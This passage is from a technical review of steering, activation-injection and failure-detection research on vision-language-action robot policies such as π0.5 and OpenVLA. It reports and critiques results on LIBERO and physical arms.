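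Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on π0.5. In LIBERO-Spatial, they required the robot to lift an object by at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it. The controller met both limits much more often than the unedited policy did and kept task success high. Steering with the value vectors of Häon and colleagues met the 10 cm maximum in about 74% of rollouts and the 20 cm minimum in none. Generating up to 100 action chunks and choosing the one that best fitted the limit worked in fewer than 10% of rollouts. It also increased computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for the controller.

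Limiting the commanded movement directly also worked well, so a height limit doesn't require access to the policy's activations. Steering is more useful for preferences that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as which part of a mug to grasp. The table gives the share of rollouts with the preferred behaviour:

| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Probe-based controller |
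|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The simulated task had 100 rollouts per method and each physical task had 50. In the last two rows, the robot only had to pick up an object, not put it in the blender or oven.

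The experiments included no comparison with equally large edits in random directions. This matters little for the blender and the oven, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the right choice 100 times out of 100. It matters more for the mug, because a random disturbance might also make the policy less likely to grasp the rim, as it usually does without edits.

Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes to 50 rollouts of the unedited policy, labelled by what the robot did. Despite the perfect scores, the probes may rely on the object's place on the table or the start of a movement towards it, rather than represent "banana" or "glass". Swapping the objects' places between the fitting and test rollouts would help to check this.

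### Adjusting the strength from the robot's movement

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the robot's measured height or speed to adjust the edit. They select ten neurons in OpenVLA by a method based on that of Häon and colleagues, using words such as "up", "left" and "forward". At each step, the error $e_t$ is the target minus the measured value, and a PID controller sets the neurons' strength to

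$$\alpha_t = K_P e_t + K_I\sum_{\tau\le t} e_\tau + K_D(e_t-e_{t-1})$$

The terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The accumulated term matters because the policy counteracts the edit. In the earlier loop example, where the policy removes 20% of the hand's distance from its target per step, holding the hand 3 cm off target requires a push of 0.6 cm per step. A term proportional to the current error, with a gain of 0.2, would alone leave the hand 1.5 cm off target, whereas the accumulated term would keep increasing the push until the hand reached 3 cm.

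Babu and colleagues also trained a second controller for each task by reinforcement learning. It sets a separate strength for each neuron, and its reward combines height or speed with task success. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the results were:

| Steering | Height | Success, height steering | Speed | Success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
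| Fixed strength 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed strength 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

The paper reports a success rate of 71.37% without steering and a lowest average of 1.8% with it. Strong fixed steering ruined the policy and did not raise the hand or make it faster on average.

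The two controllers preserved task success largely because they barely steered. Babu and colleagues prefer to measure how far and how long the hand stays above a height threshold, because average height includes the phases of a task when the hand is low. On that measure, the PID controller gained only 1 to 2% in each suite, far less than the variation in the data. A fixed steering strength of 5 had about as little effect on both task success and this measure.

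The PID controller for speed probably used units other than cm/s in its calculation, such as metres per second. The published target is 30 cm/s and the average speed is about 14 cm/s, so with $K_P = 4$ the proportional term alone would be around 64. The controller would then cap the strength at 20, and nearly every rollout failed when the strength was fixed at that value. Success stayed normal under the PID controller, which fits a calculation in metres per second, where the proportional term would be only about 0.64.

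Steering worked better on simulated versions of pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, another set of robot demonstrations. The unsteered policy moved at 16.9 cm/s and succeeded in 40% of rollouts. The PID controller raised these figures to 18.9 cm/s and 45.8%, and the learned controller to 21.4 cm/s and 48.9%. Steering at a fixed strength of 20 gave the highest speed, 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. Adaptive steering gave part of this speed increase without reducing success. The learned controller's higher success is less surprising than the PID controller's, because its training rewarded success directly.

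### Control without an interpretable feature

A learned controller can also operate on SAE features. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. They trained an SAE on an activation of just 30 numbers and selected the features whose activity correlated most with measures of the desired behaviour. A small second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then edits each selected feature $j$ at every step:

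$$z'_j = m_j z_j + c_j$$

The multiplier $m_j$ lies between 0.5 and 10, and the offset $c_j$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Only the offset can switch on an inactive feature. The SAE's output then replaces the original activation. On a task that required groups of four to fly in a square, making this replacement without editing any features raised the error only from 0.280 to 0.284.

Das and colleagues compared several kinds of edit on a task in which each quadrotor had to follow a changing target velocity. They tested every method in the same 1,000 environments:

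| Edit | Velocity error | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 m/s | 99.0% |
| Fixed addition of one SAE feature | 0.305 m/s | 99.0% |
| Linear probe with the smallest edit | 0.294 m/s | 99.0% |
| Learned multipliers only | 0.318 m/s | 98.8% |
| Learned offsets only | 0.129 m/s | 80.6% |
| Learned multipliers and offsets | 0.085 m/s | 98.7% |

The second and third rows adapt the methods of Swann and colleagues and of Buurmeijer and colleagues. The probe did slightly better than the single SAE feature, but both did much worse than the learned edits. A fixed addition to the activations can't adjust when the target changes, and neither method was trained on the task's reward. The table therefore gives more evidence about the value of that training than about the choice between probes and SAEs.

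In another task, the quadrotors had to avoid surveillance cameras. The original policy receives no information about the cameras, so none of its features could represent them. Das and colleagues instead selected features related to sideways motion, speed and clearance. They gave the camera information to the second network, which decided when to use these features to change the flight path. This reduced sightings from about 3,597 to 1,151 per episode.

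Such control can work even with directions that have no clear meaning. Suppose editing one arbitrary direction moves a robot's hand by (1, 1) and editing another moves it by (1, −0.5). Adding two thirds of the first and subtracting two thirds of the second moves the hand straight up by (0, 1), although neither direction represents "up". More generally, if the policy responds roughly linearly, a few random directions are usually enough to produce any small movement. A controller trained by trial and error can find the right combination without anyone interpreting the directions.

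Das and colleagues found that the SAE helped. When the second network edited all 30 numbers of the activation directly, the formation error rose from 0.086 to 0.797 and only 66.6% of episodes were free of collisions. This comparison removed both the SAE and the feature selection, so the advantage may come from giving the second network fewer quantities to control. Training the second network on the same number of randomly chosen SAE features would test whether the choice of features mattered.

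### Steering towards successful rollouts

Other methods use a policy's successes and failures to choose a steering direction. Lei and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changes such as new backgrounds and object layouts. They chose 15 tasks on which the policy had mixed results, and collected up to ten successful and up to ten failed rollouts per task. For every layer and action token in the action expert, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations that preceded failure from the rest.

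The classifier's weight vector $v$ becomes the steering direction. At one action token per layer, in the last of the ten refinement steps, the method changes the activation $r$ to

$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length, and the sign $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Lei and colleagues used the token whose classifier did best on held-out rollouts. They tuned the strength separately for each task, with 20 rollouts at each of five values, and tried the opposite sign if success kept falling as the strength increased.

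In 150 further rollouts per task, steering raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%. An edit in a random direction gave 44.0%, so disturbing the policy was not enough to improve it, although the paper reports only one such direction. Steering with the difference between the average activations of successful and failed rollouts at the same positions gave 62.6%. Generating 16 action chunks and choosing one with a classifier gave 58.6% and took about eight times as long. On a physical arm, steering increased successes from 12 to 22 of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 of 50 at pulling out a USB connector.

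The signs of $s$ that worked best contradict the obvious interpretation that the edit moves the policy away from a state of failure. The classifier is trained to give higher values for failure, so $s=-1$ should help. Yet $s=+1$, which steers towards "failure", worked better in six of the 15 tasks and was the setting for both physical tasks. Average success in those six tasks rose from 34% to 62%, a larger gain than the rise from 51% to 69% in the nine tasks where $s=-1$ worked better.

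Lei and colleagues suggest that the direction represents some quantity that is too strong in some tasks and too weak in others. Ahmed and colleagues found that directions that predict a movement in the same action expert push the arm the opposite way, which may also be a factor. The labels may matter too. A step in a failed rollout counts as failure only once the hand has left the region covered by successful rollouts, so the classifier could be detecting an unusual hand position.

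The directions did not reliably transfer between versions of a task. For "put the bowl on the plate", a direction fitted to a version with a changed background raised success from 62% to 86% in a version with a changed layout. Failures in both versions usually involved an inaccurate grasp. In a task with a can of soup, a direction fitted to one version reduced success in another. The policy confused the soup with butter in the first version and with salad dressing in the second.

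In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) also contrast successful and failed rollouts, but they use conceptors instead of a single direction. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is large and shrinks the others. If the activations have mean squared size $\lambda$ along a direction, the matrix multiplies that direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+c)$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c=1$, a direction with $\lambda=9$ keeps 90% of its size and one with $\lambda=0.1$ keeps 9%.

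According to Lei and colleagues, the tests of COAST used imperfect policies, such as early fine-tuning checkpoints, on tasks like those in the original benchmark. Their own tests used a fully trained policy on altered tasks. Differences in success between the two methods would therefore partly reflect how much each policy could improve.

### One direction or several

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* uses blocks that each group three coordinates into one feature. Like a conceptor, a block can act on multiple directions at once. The paper compares blocks with single SAE directions in closed-loop trials of MolmoAct2. The instruction asked for one object, and the experimenters replaced selected features at the noun with those for another object. They fixed the features beforehand and varied the positions of the objects and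 basket in every trial.

With blocks, the robot chose the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, it chose that object in 53 and completed the task in 45. Four of the seven wrong choices came from one pair, in which the instruction named a towel and the edit substituted a computer mouse.

The SAE is a stronger baseline here than in earlier studies because it was trained on the same 52 million unpooled activations as the blocks. But the average block edit used 2.3 blocks, or about seven coordinates, while the average SAE edit used only 2.5 features. Allowing seven SAE features would show whether the blocks' advantage comes from grouping the coordinates or from having more of them.

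The paper also uses a feature to change a policy through its training data. One block in π0.5 was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp and at none of 25 moments during successful grasps. The experimenters searched DROID for similar activity and found it in 6.5% of the demonstrations. They then fine-tuned a new policy so that it did not learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the action tokens.

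To test recovery, experimenters closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and measured how long the policy took to reopen it. The main table gives averages of 3.1 seconds for ordinary training and 12.9 seconds for training without the selected actions. Excluding a similar number of actions at random gave 4.3 seconds, and the best alternative selection method gave 5.7. The paper's text instead reports an increase from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, with five trials per method rather than the table's 15. Both sets of figures show a large effect. The policy trained without the selected actions completed its task in all 20 undisturbed trials, so the exclusion had not made it worse overall.

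This is good evidence that the block can be used to find demonstrations that teach the policy to recover. It doesn't show that the block causes recovery while the policy runs, because the experimenters made no edits during rollouts. It also doesn't show that the feature needs several dimensions. One alternative method used a single direction, but the experimenters fitted it to activations averaged over tokens, and they didn't try selecting the data with SAE features.

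## How scene, instruction and location select an action

A policy normally chooses which object to pick from its camera images and the instruction, and steering can change that choice, for example from a plastic bowl to a glass one. The choice may depend more on where bowls stood in the demonstrations than on recognising the bowl. Policies that succeed in more than 90% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts often fail when someone moves the objects.

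LIBERO's own tests rarely expose this problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy that had memorised one movement per task could therefore score well.

LIBERO-PRO varies the scene, the instruction and the objects' locations. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO-Goal rollout, and π0.5 succeeded in 38%. In one demonstration, the instruction was to put salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

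The distance an object must move before a policy fails is less certain. In a separate test with increasing displacements, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO never defines these units and the position test on the benchmark's leaderboard has no setting for distance. If the unit is a metre, the policies failed completely only beyond about 20 or 40 cm, so the test doesn't show that they fail after a shift of a few centimetres.

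*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports less severe failures. When the object layout changed, OpenVLA succeeded in only 28.5% of rollouts, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 74.2%. Changing the robot's starting pose reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 31.9%. Newer results are higher. In the comparison by *ΔWAM* (2026), π0.5 reached 85.7% over all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. The paper's own method reached 87.8% but did not solve large rearrangements.

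When an object has been moved, a policy could fail because it aims at the old position, or because it locates the object correctly but can't carry out an unfamiliar reach. Zhou and colleagues saw the hand move towards the old position even after small shifts, which supports the first explanation. Grant and colleagues transferred activations between rollouts to find out what inside a policy determines where the hand goes.

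### Injecting one rollout's activations into another

In activation injection, Grant and colleagues record a policy's activations during one rollout, the source, then run the policy on a different task, the destination. Each time the policy computes new actions, they overwrite its activations at chosen layers with those from the same point in the source rollout. The policy still receives the camera images and instruction of the destination task.

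They measure the effect by comparing sequences of actions:

$$\Delta = \cos(a_{\text{injected}}, a_{\text{source}}) - \cos(a_{\text{injected}}, a_{\text{destination}})$$

A rollout counts as following the source if $\Delta$ is above 0.05, as following the destination if $\Delta$ is below −0.05, and as a tie otherwise. In the main results, the override rate is the share of non-tied rollouts that follow the source. If 59 of 100 rollouts followed the source, one followed the destination and 40 were ties, the override rate would be 59/60, or 98%.

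| Model | Rollouts | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included | Success on destination task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by arm velocity, 180 rollouts) | 0.0% |

Of the three rates above 90%, only π0.5's is unaffected by ties. X-VLA's rate falls by 60 points when ties are included, and GR00T's depends on whether one compares commanded actions or arm velocity. SmolVLA's average combines an override rate of 78.6% for injection into the action expert with one of 25.6% for injection into the backbone.

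A rate near 50% is weak evidence of override, because any disturbed movement will be slightly closer to one task than to the other. When Grant and colleagues replaced the injected activations in π0.5 with random vectors of the same length, 45.5% of 200 rollouts were closer to the source task.

The override rate responds largely to the general direction of movement, so a high rate does not mean that the robot carried out the source task's movements in order. In one experiment with π0.5, shuffling the recorded steps lowered the rate only from 100% to 87.0%. In a stricter comparison based on the shape of the hand's path, the path resembled the source task's more closely in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts and 86.4% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, but in only 45.8% of 24 rollouts on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the long-task result to injected rollouts that ended early.

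### Moved objects on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e arm with a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks. They exchanged activations between putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one:

| Edit | Robot stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Robot moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
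| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight unsuccessful trials with the toy, the arm still reached for it first, but failed to grasp it.

Grant and colleagues then moved the source task's object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and its gripper closed on nothing. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. They conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", sequences of movements tied to fixed places in the workspace.

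The injection would produce this result in almost any policy. Grant and colleagues overwrote all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, and the policy computes its output directly from the last layer. The action at a control step therefore becomes $g(h_t^{\text{source}})$, which no longer depends on the current observation.

If recorded activations determine every refinement step, the changes that the expert adds to its starting noise $\varepsilon$ sum to $a_{\text{source}}-\varepsilon_{\text{source}}$, and the new action is

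$$a' = a_{\text{source}} + (\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{source}})$$

With the same starting noise, $a'$ is exactly the recorded action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the source's noise on the physical arm. The arm therefore repeated the recorded movements regardless of what its cameras showed, and would have missed the moved object even if the policy normally tracked objects perfectly.

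Without injection, the robot reached the moved object when given the source task's instruction. This is better evidence about the policy, and it counts against the policy aiming at a fixed target, at least for these tasks and distances. Grant and colleagues also attribute the locking to coordinates to the injected program.

Their other controls don't distinguish a coordinate-bound policy from a replay. Random vectors at the last layer produce random movements, so they wouldn't make the robot perform the source task in either case. The override rate stayed at 54 of 54 when the fine-tuning data was cut to a tenth, but a replay would work equally well with any amount of training data.

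The simulated rollouts used fresh noise, so the injected actions were not exact copies. In two examples, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had length 1.03. An error of 2.18 at right angles to that action would reduce the cosine similarity with the source to 0.43. The rollout could still count as following the source, because the override rate depends only on which task is closer.

Grant and colleagues also mixed recorded and current activations, giving the recorded ones a weight of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.25$, 4 of 35 rollouts followed the source, and at $\alpha=0.5$, 34 of 35 did. They interpret this as a bias that grows with the strength of the injection, but a mixture of two movements would produce the same result. They mixed the activations at two successive layers, so if the last layer mostly passes on its input, only about $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the current activation would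 survive. This is 56% at $\alpha=0.25$ and 25% at $\alpha=0.5$, so the switch comes roughly where the recorded movement begins to outweigh the current one.

Injecting activations only at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the later layers, left unedited, could still use the current images to adjust the movement. The hand should go to the toy's new position if the injected activations encode "pick up the toy", and to the old position if they encode a place. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the target becomes fixed. The experimenters would have to use the same starting noise, since the expert's early activations also contain the draft action.

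Such a test still couldn't distinguish a position in the workspace from a position relative to the rest of the scene. Grant and colleagues suggest separating the two by moving the whole simulated world as a unit, but they did not try it.

Some results from unedited policies suggest that they depend on familiar locations. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed all 25 rollouts from one range of random seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA also failed all 25, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23. Changing the object named in the instruction had no detectable effect on where π0.5's hand ended up, although the test in LIBERO-Spatial had only 60 rollouts.

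### Success without an instruction

As OpenVLA-OFT's results in LIBERO-Object suggested, a policy may not need the instruction if the scene alone identifies the task. Grant and colleagues also gave the other models an empty one. The table shows success with the correct instruction, then with the empty one:

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
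| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | | | |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | | 83.0% → 67.0% |

In LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks all share one scene, the success rate never exceeded 12% without an instruction. LIBERO-Plus reports that, with changed instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of LIBERO-Object rollouts but only 53.2% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts.

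The results for LIBERO-Object are harder to explain by what the scene reveals. OpenVLA-OFT barely needed the instruction there, but SmolVLA failed all 500 rollouts without it. An empty instruction removes information and is also an unfamiliar input, and either can cause failure. SmolVLA fine-tuned for another simulator, MetaWorld, still succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction. The figures for π0.5 and for SmolVLA on LIBERO come from a single starting layout per task, so 500 rollouts cover only ten scenes.

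A policy can depend on an instruction without acting on its full meaning. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 instructions not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts. Yet linear probes on late layers identified the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions.

In an earlier version of their paper, Grant and colleagues claimed that vision "completely dominates" language, and that policies did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The current figures contradict this, especially π0.5's fall from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal.

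The original claim also relied on an injection experiment. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with an empty instruction and injected backbone activations from a rollout with the correct instruction, which restored almost identical actions. They took this as evidence that visual information was enough. But π0.5 had computed those activations with the instruction present, so the injection could have restored information from the instruction too.

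### Choosing the goal in the backbone

A later experiment by Grant and colleagues supports that explanation. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited the backbone's activations to carry the goal of a chosen task. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, they replaced the activations at the instruction's tokens with averages recorded under the true instruction. For the others, they added the difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. (The signal that pooling destroyed in X-VLA was one of these edits.) The table gives the number of rollouts in which the robot completed the chosen task:

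| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler with the chosen task's edit | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler with another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
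| Filler with a random edit | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

In four of the five models, the edit restored the goal and neither control did. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. In π0.5, adding one direction to all the instruction's tokens at layer 2 succeeded in 113 of 150 trials. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot test, which suggests that the policy processes the instruction in its early layers.

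This is strong evidence that these backbones represent a goal that the rest of the policy uses. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the edit can override a competing instruction, so the result does not establish full control over the goal. They also recorded the activations in the same scenes, so the edit may specify either the bowl or its location.

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting another task's activations into the expert sent the hand to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone usually made the arm stall. Probes also recovered the state of the world better from SmolVLA's expert than from its backbone.

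The division is less clear in π0.5. Probes identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy in the backbone and 66.4% in the expert. The expert must carry some information about the goal, since different goals require different movements. Because the expert produces the movements, edits there will tend to affect them more directly, even if both networks help choose the goal.

### Which words affect the action expert

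Deleting the instruction tests the effect of language as a whole. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) also changed particular words and traced the effect through the action experts of π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7. They made five kinds of change to the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms ("apple" with "fruit"), reversing directions such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

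The exact way to measure a layer's effect is activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the policy with the changed instruction but restores the activation at one layer to its value under the original instruction. If $M$ is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = M(\text{original activation restored at } \ell) - M(\text{changed instruction})$$

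This takes a separate run for each layer and position, so Wulff and Cangelosi used it only to check selected layers. Their main analysis relies on a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

$$E_\ell \approx (h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{changed}})^\top \nabla_{h_\ell} M$$

The approximation assumes that the error changes linearly. If the error is $M=h^2$, for example, moving $h$ from 1 to −2 raises it by 3, but the approximation predicts a fall of 6.

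By this approximation, the early layers of both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions. Both models also reacted to an empty instruction. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as replacing a noun with a synonym. This is possibly because the scene often makes the object obvious, while a word such as "left" may be the only way to tell two plates apart.

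The approximation had a correlation of 0.946 with exact patching for GR00T, but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, it predicted a large positive effect where exact patching found a negative one. By the formula, a negative value means that restoring the original instruction reduced the error, as expected. The paper's discussion of late layers interprets negative values the opposite way, so the sizes of the effects are easier to trust than their signs.

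Wulff and Cangelosi ran no closed-loop tests, and they always compared the policy's output with the original demonstration. If "left" in the instruction becomes "right" and the policy correctly aims right, its error rises. The study can therefore show that a word affects the movement, but not that the policy understands it.

They consider their results consistent with those of Grant and colleagues, whom they cite for the earlier claim that fine-tuned VLAs rely on vision alone. But their evidence fits the newer results better, since π0.5's success on the same long tasks falls from 86.4% to 56.6% without an instruction.

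### Combining two instructions inside π0

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, also found that activations at the instruction's tokens can select a task. He ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each task and averaged the activations at each text position and layer over all time steps. He calls the result a text latent, $\mathcal T$. Then he replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added $\mathcal T$ to the residual stream at those positions:

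| Condition | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank instruction | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank instruction with text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |

Li then tested whether π0 could combine parts of different tasks. Each of his 20 new tasks requires a grasp from one familiar task and a placement from another. For example, the policy has learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, and now has to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 succeeded in only 9% of rollouts, and none of the other VLAs he tested exceeded 21%.

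To combine the tasks, Li kept the new instruction and changed the text activations gradually from one task's latent to the other's. His formula simplifies to

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + (1-2\alpha_t)(\mathcal T_1-\mathcal T_2), \qquad \alpha_t = t/\lambda$$

At the start, the edit adds the first task's latent and subtracts the second's. It fades to zero halfway through, then reverses and reaches full strength at step $\lambda$. With this edit, π0 succeeded in 83% of rollouts.

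The result shows that π0 already had the movements for these tasks and that text activations could trigger them in a new combination. However, the experimenter supplied the plan by choosing the two tasks and the time over which to switch between them. Li set this time, $\lambda$, to the average length of a LIBERO task, but shortened it to 14 steps in one task where the bottle stood close to the bowl.

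Even this success may depend on objects being in familiar places. Li found that when the instruction named an object, the VLAs he tested moved to where that object had been in the demonstrations, regardless of its current position, which he calls spatial overfitting. However, π0.5 on a physical robot reached the moved object without injection, perhaps because its demonstrations varied more in layout than LIBERO's.

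Researchers can use the text latent to test what the instruction's activations specify, because the image tokens and the action expert can still respond to the scene. They could move the cream cheese, blank out the instruction and add the latent for picking it up. If the hand goes to the old position, repeating the trial with the written instruction instead of the latent would show whether the latent carried that position over from the demonstrations or π0 goes there anyway.

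## Detecting and explaining failures from features

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a monitor that uses the policy's features might show which of two errors occurred. If the "gripper closing next" feature is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, this suggests that the policy started closing the gripper too early. If both features are active while the gripper is still 5 cm away, the policy's distance estimate is probably wrong.

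Most robot failure detectors reduce the policy's activations to a single score and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. They don't try to explain the failure in terms of features.

### Detectors with a single score

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) is a small network that predicts failure from a VLA's last-layer activations, combined into one vector $e_t$ per step. Its training data are successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, each with one label for the whole rollout. One version passes every vector through a two-layer network $g$ and adds up the results:

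$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Each step adds an amount between 0 and 1. Training pushes these amounts up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM.

Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of known successful rollouts to calculate an upper limit for each time step. If new successful rollouts come from the same distribution, at most a chosen share of them, such as 5%, should ever cross the limit. New tasks can break this condition, and false alarms exceeded the chosen share in three of five test settings.

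A detector could also appear to work just by counting time. LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot completes the task, while failed rollouts run to the time limit, so the rule $s_t=t$ would perfectly separate successful rollouts from failed ones. Gu and colleagues therefore compared LIBERO scores at the timestep when each task's shortest rollout ended.

On simulated tasks absent from training, the best version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78. AUROC here is the probability that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one. The best alternative, which compared activations with stored ones from successes and failures, reached 0.74. On a physical Franka arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures were more varied on the physical arm. In simulation, the same kind of policy often failed with its arm in an odd position outside the camera's view,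 which a detector can recognise without information about what led to it.

Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid it by combining two warning signs that require no failed rollouts. One is how far the last-layer activation $h_j$ at action token $j$ lies from the activations on the fine-tuning data, which have mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$:

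$$d_j^2 = (h_j-\mu_j)^\top\,\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(h_j-\mu_j)$$

The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over the tokens. This distance gives more weight to shifts in directions where the activations normally vary little. The action expert's activations also depend on its random starting noise, so Seligmann and colleagues always use the same noise and take the activations at the first refinement step.

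The other sign is disagreement between successive action chunks. If a robot carries out 10 of 50 planned actions and then plans again, it has two plans for the next 40 actions. The detector measures how far the planned hand positions differ, relative to how far the hand is supposed to move, and smooths the result over time. This method doesn't need activations, but it doesn't work if the robot completes each chunk before planning again.

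On LIBERO-Plus, the two signs and their combination gave these averages:

| Warning sign | X-VLA, accuracy | X-VLA, lateness | π0.5, accuracy | π0.5, lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between chunks | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Distance of activations | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. Lateness rises when alarms come late or not at all.

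Adding activations gave earlier warnings for X-VLA but didn't make detection more accurate for either policy. On six physical tasks with π0.5, disagreement between chunks of planned movements detected failures with an average accuracy of 0.83 alone and 0.77 when combined with activations. Much of the evidence of failure is therefore available from the planned movements alone. Activations helped more when a policy kept retrying the same movement. Neither signal is likely to catch a policy that smoothly comes to a stop or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction.

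### Warnings that leave time to recover

An alarm is of little use once the policy can no longer complete the task. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated when that happens for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long. They restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts and ran the policy about four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the moment after which almost none of these runs succeeded.

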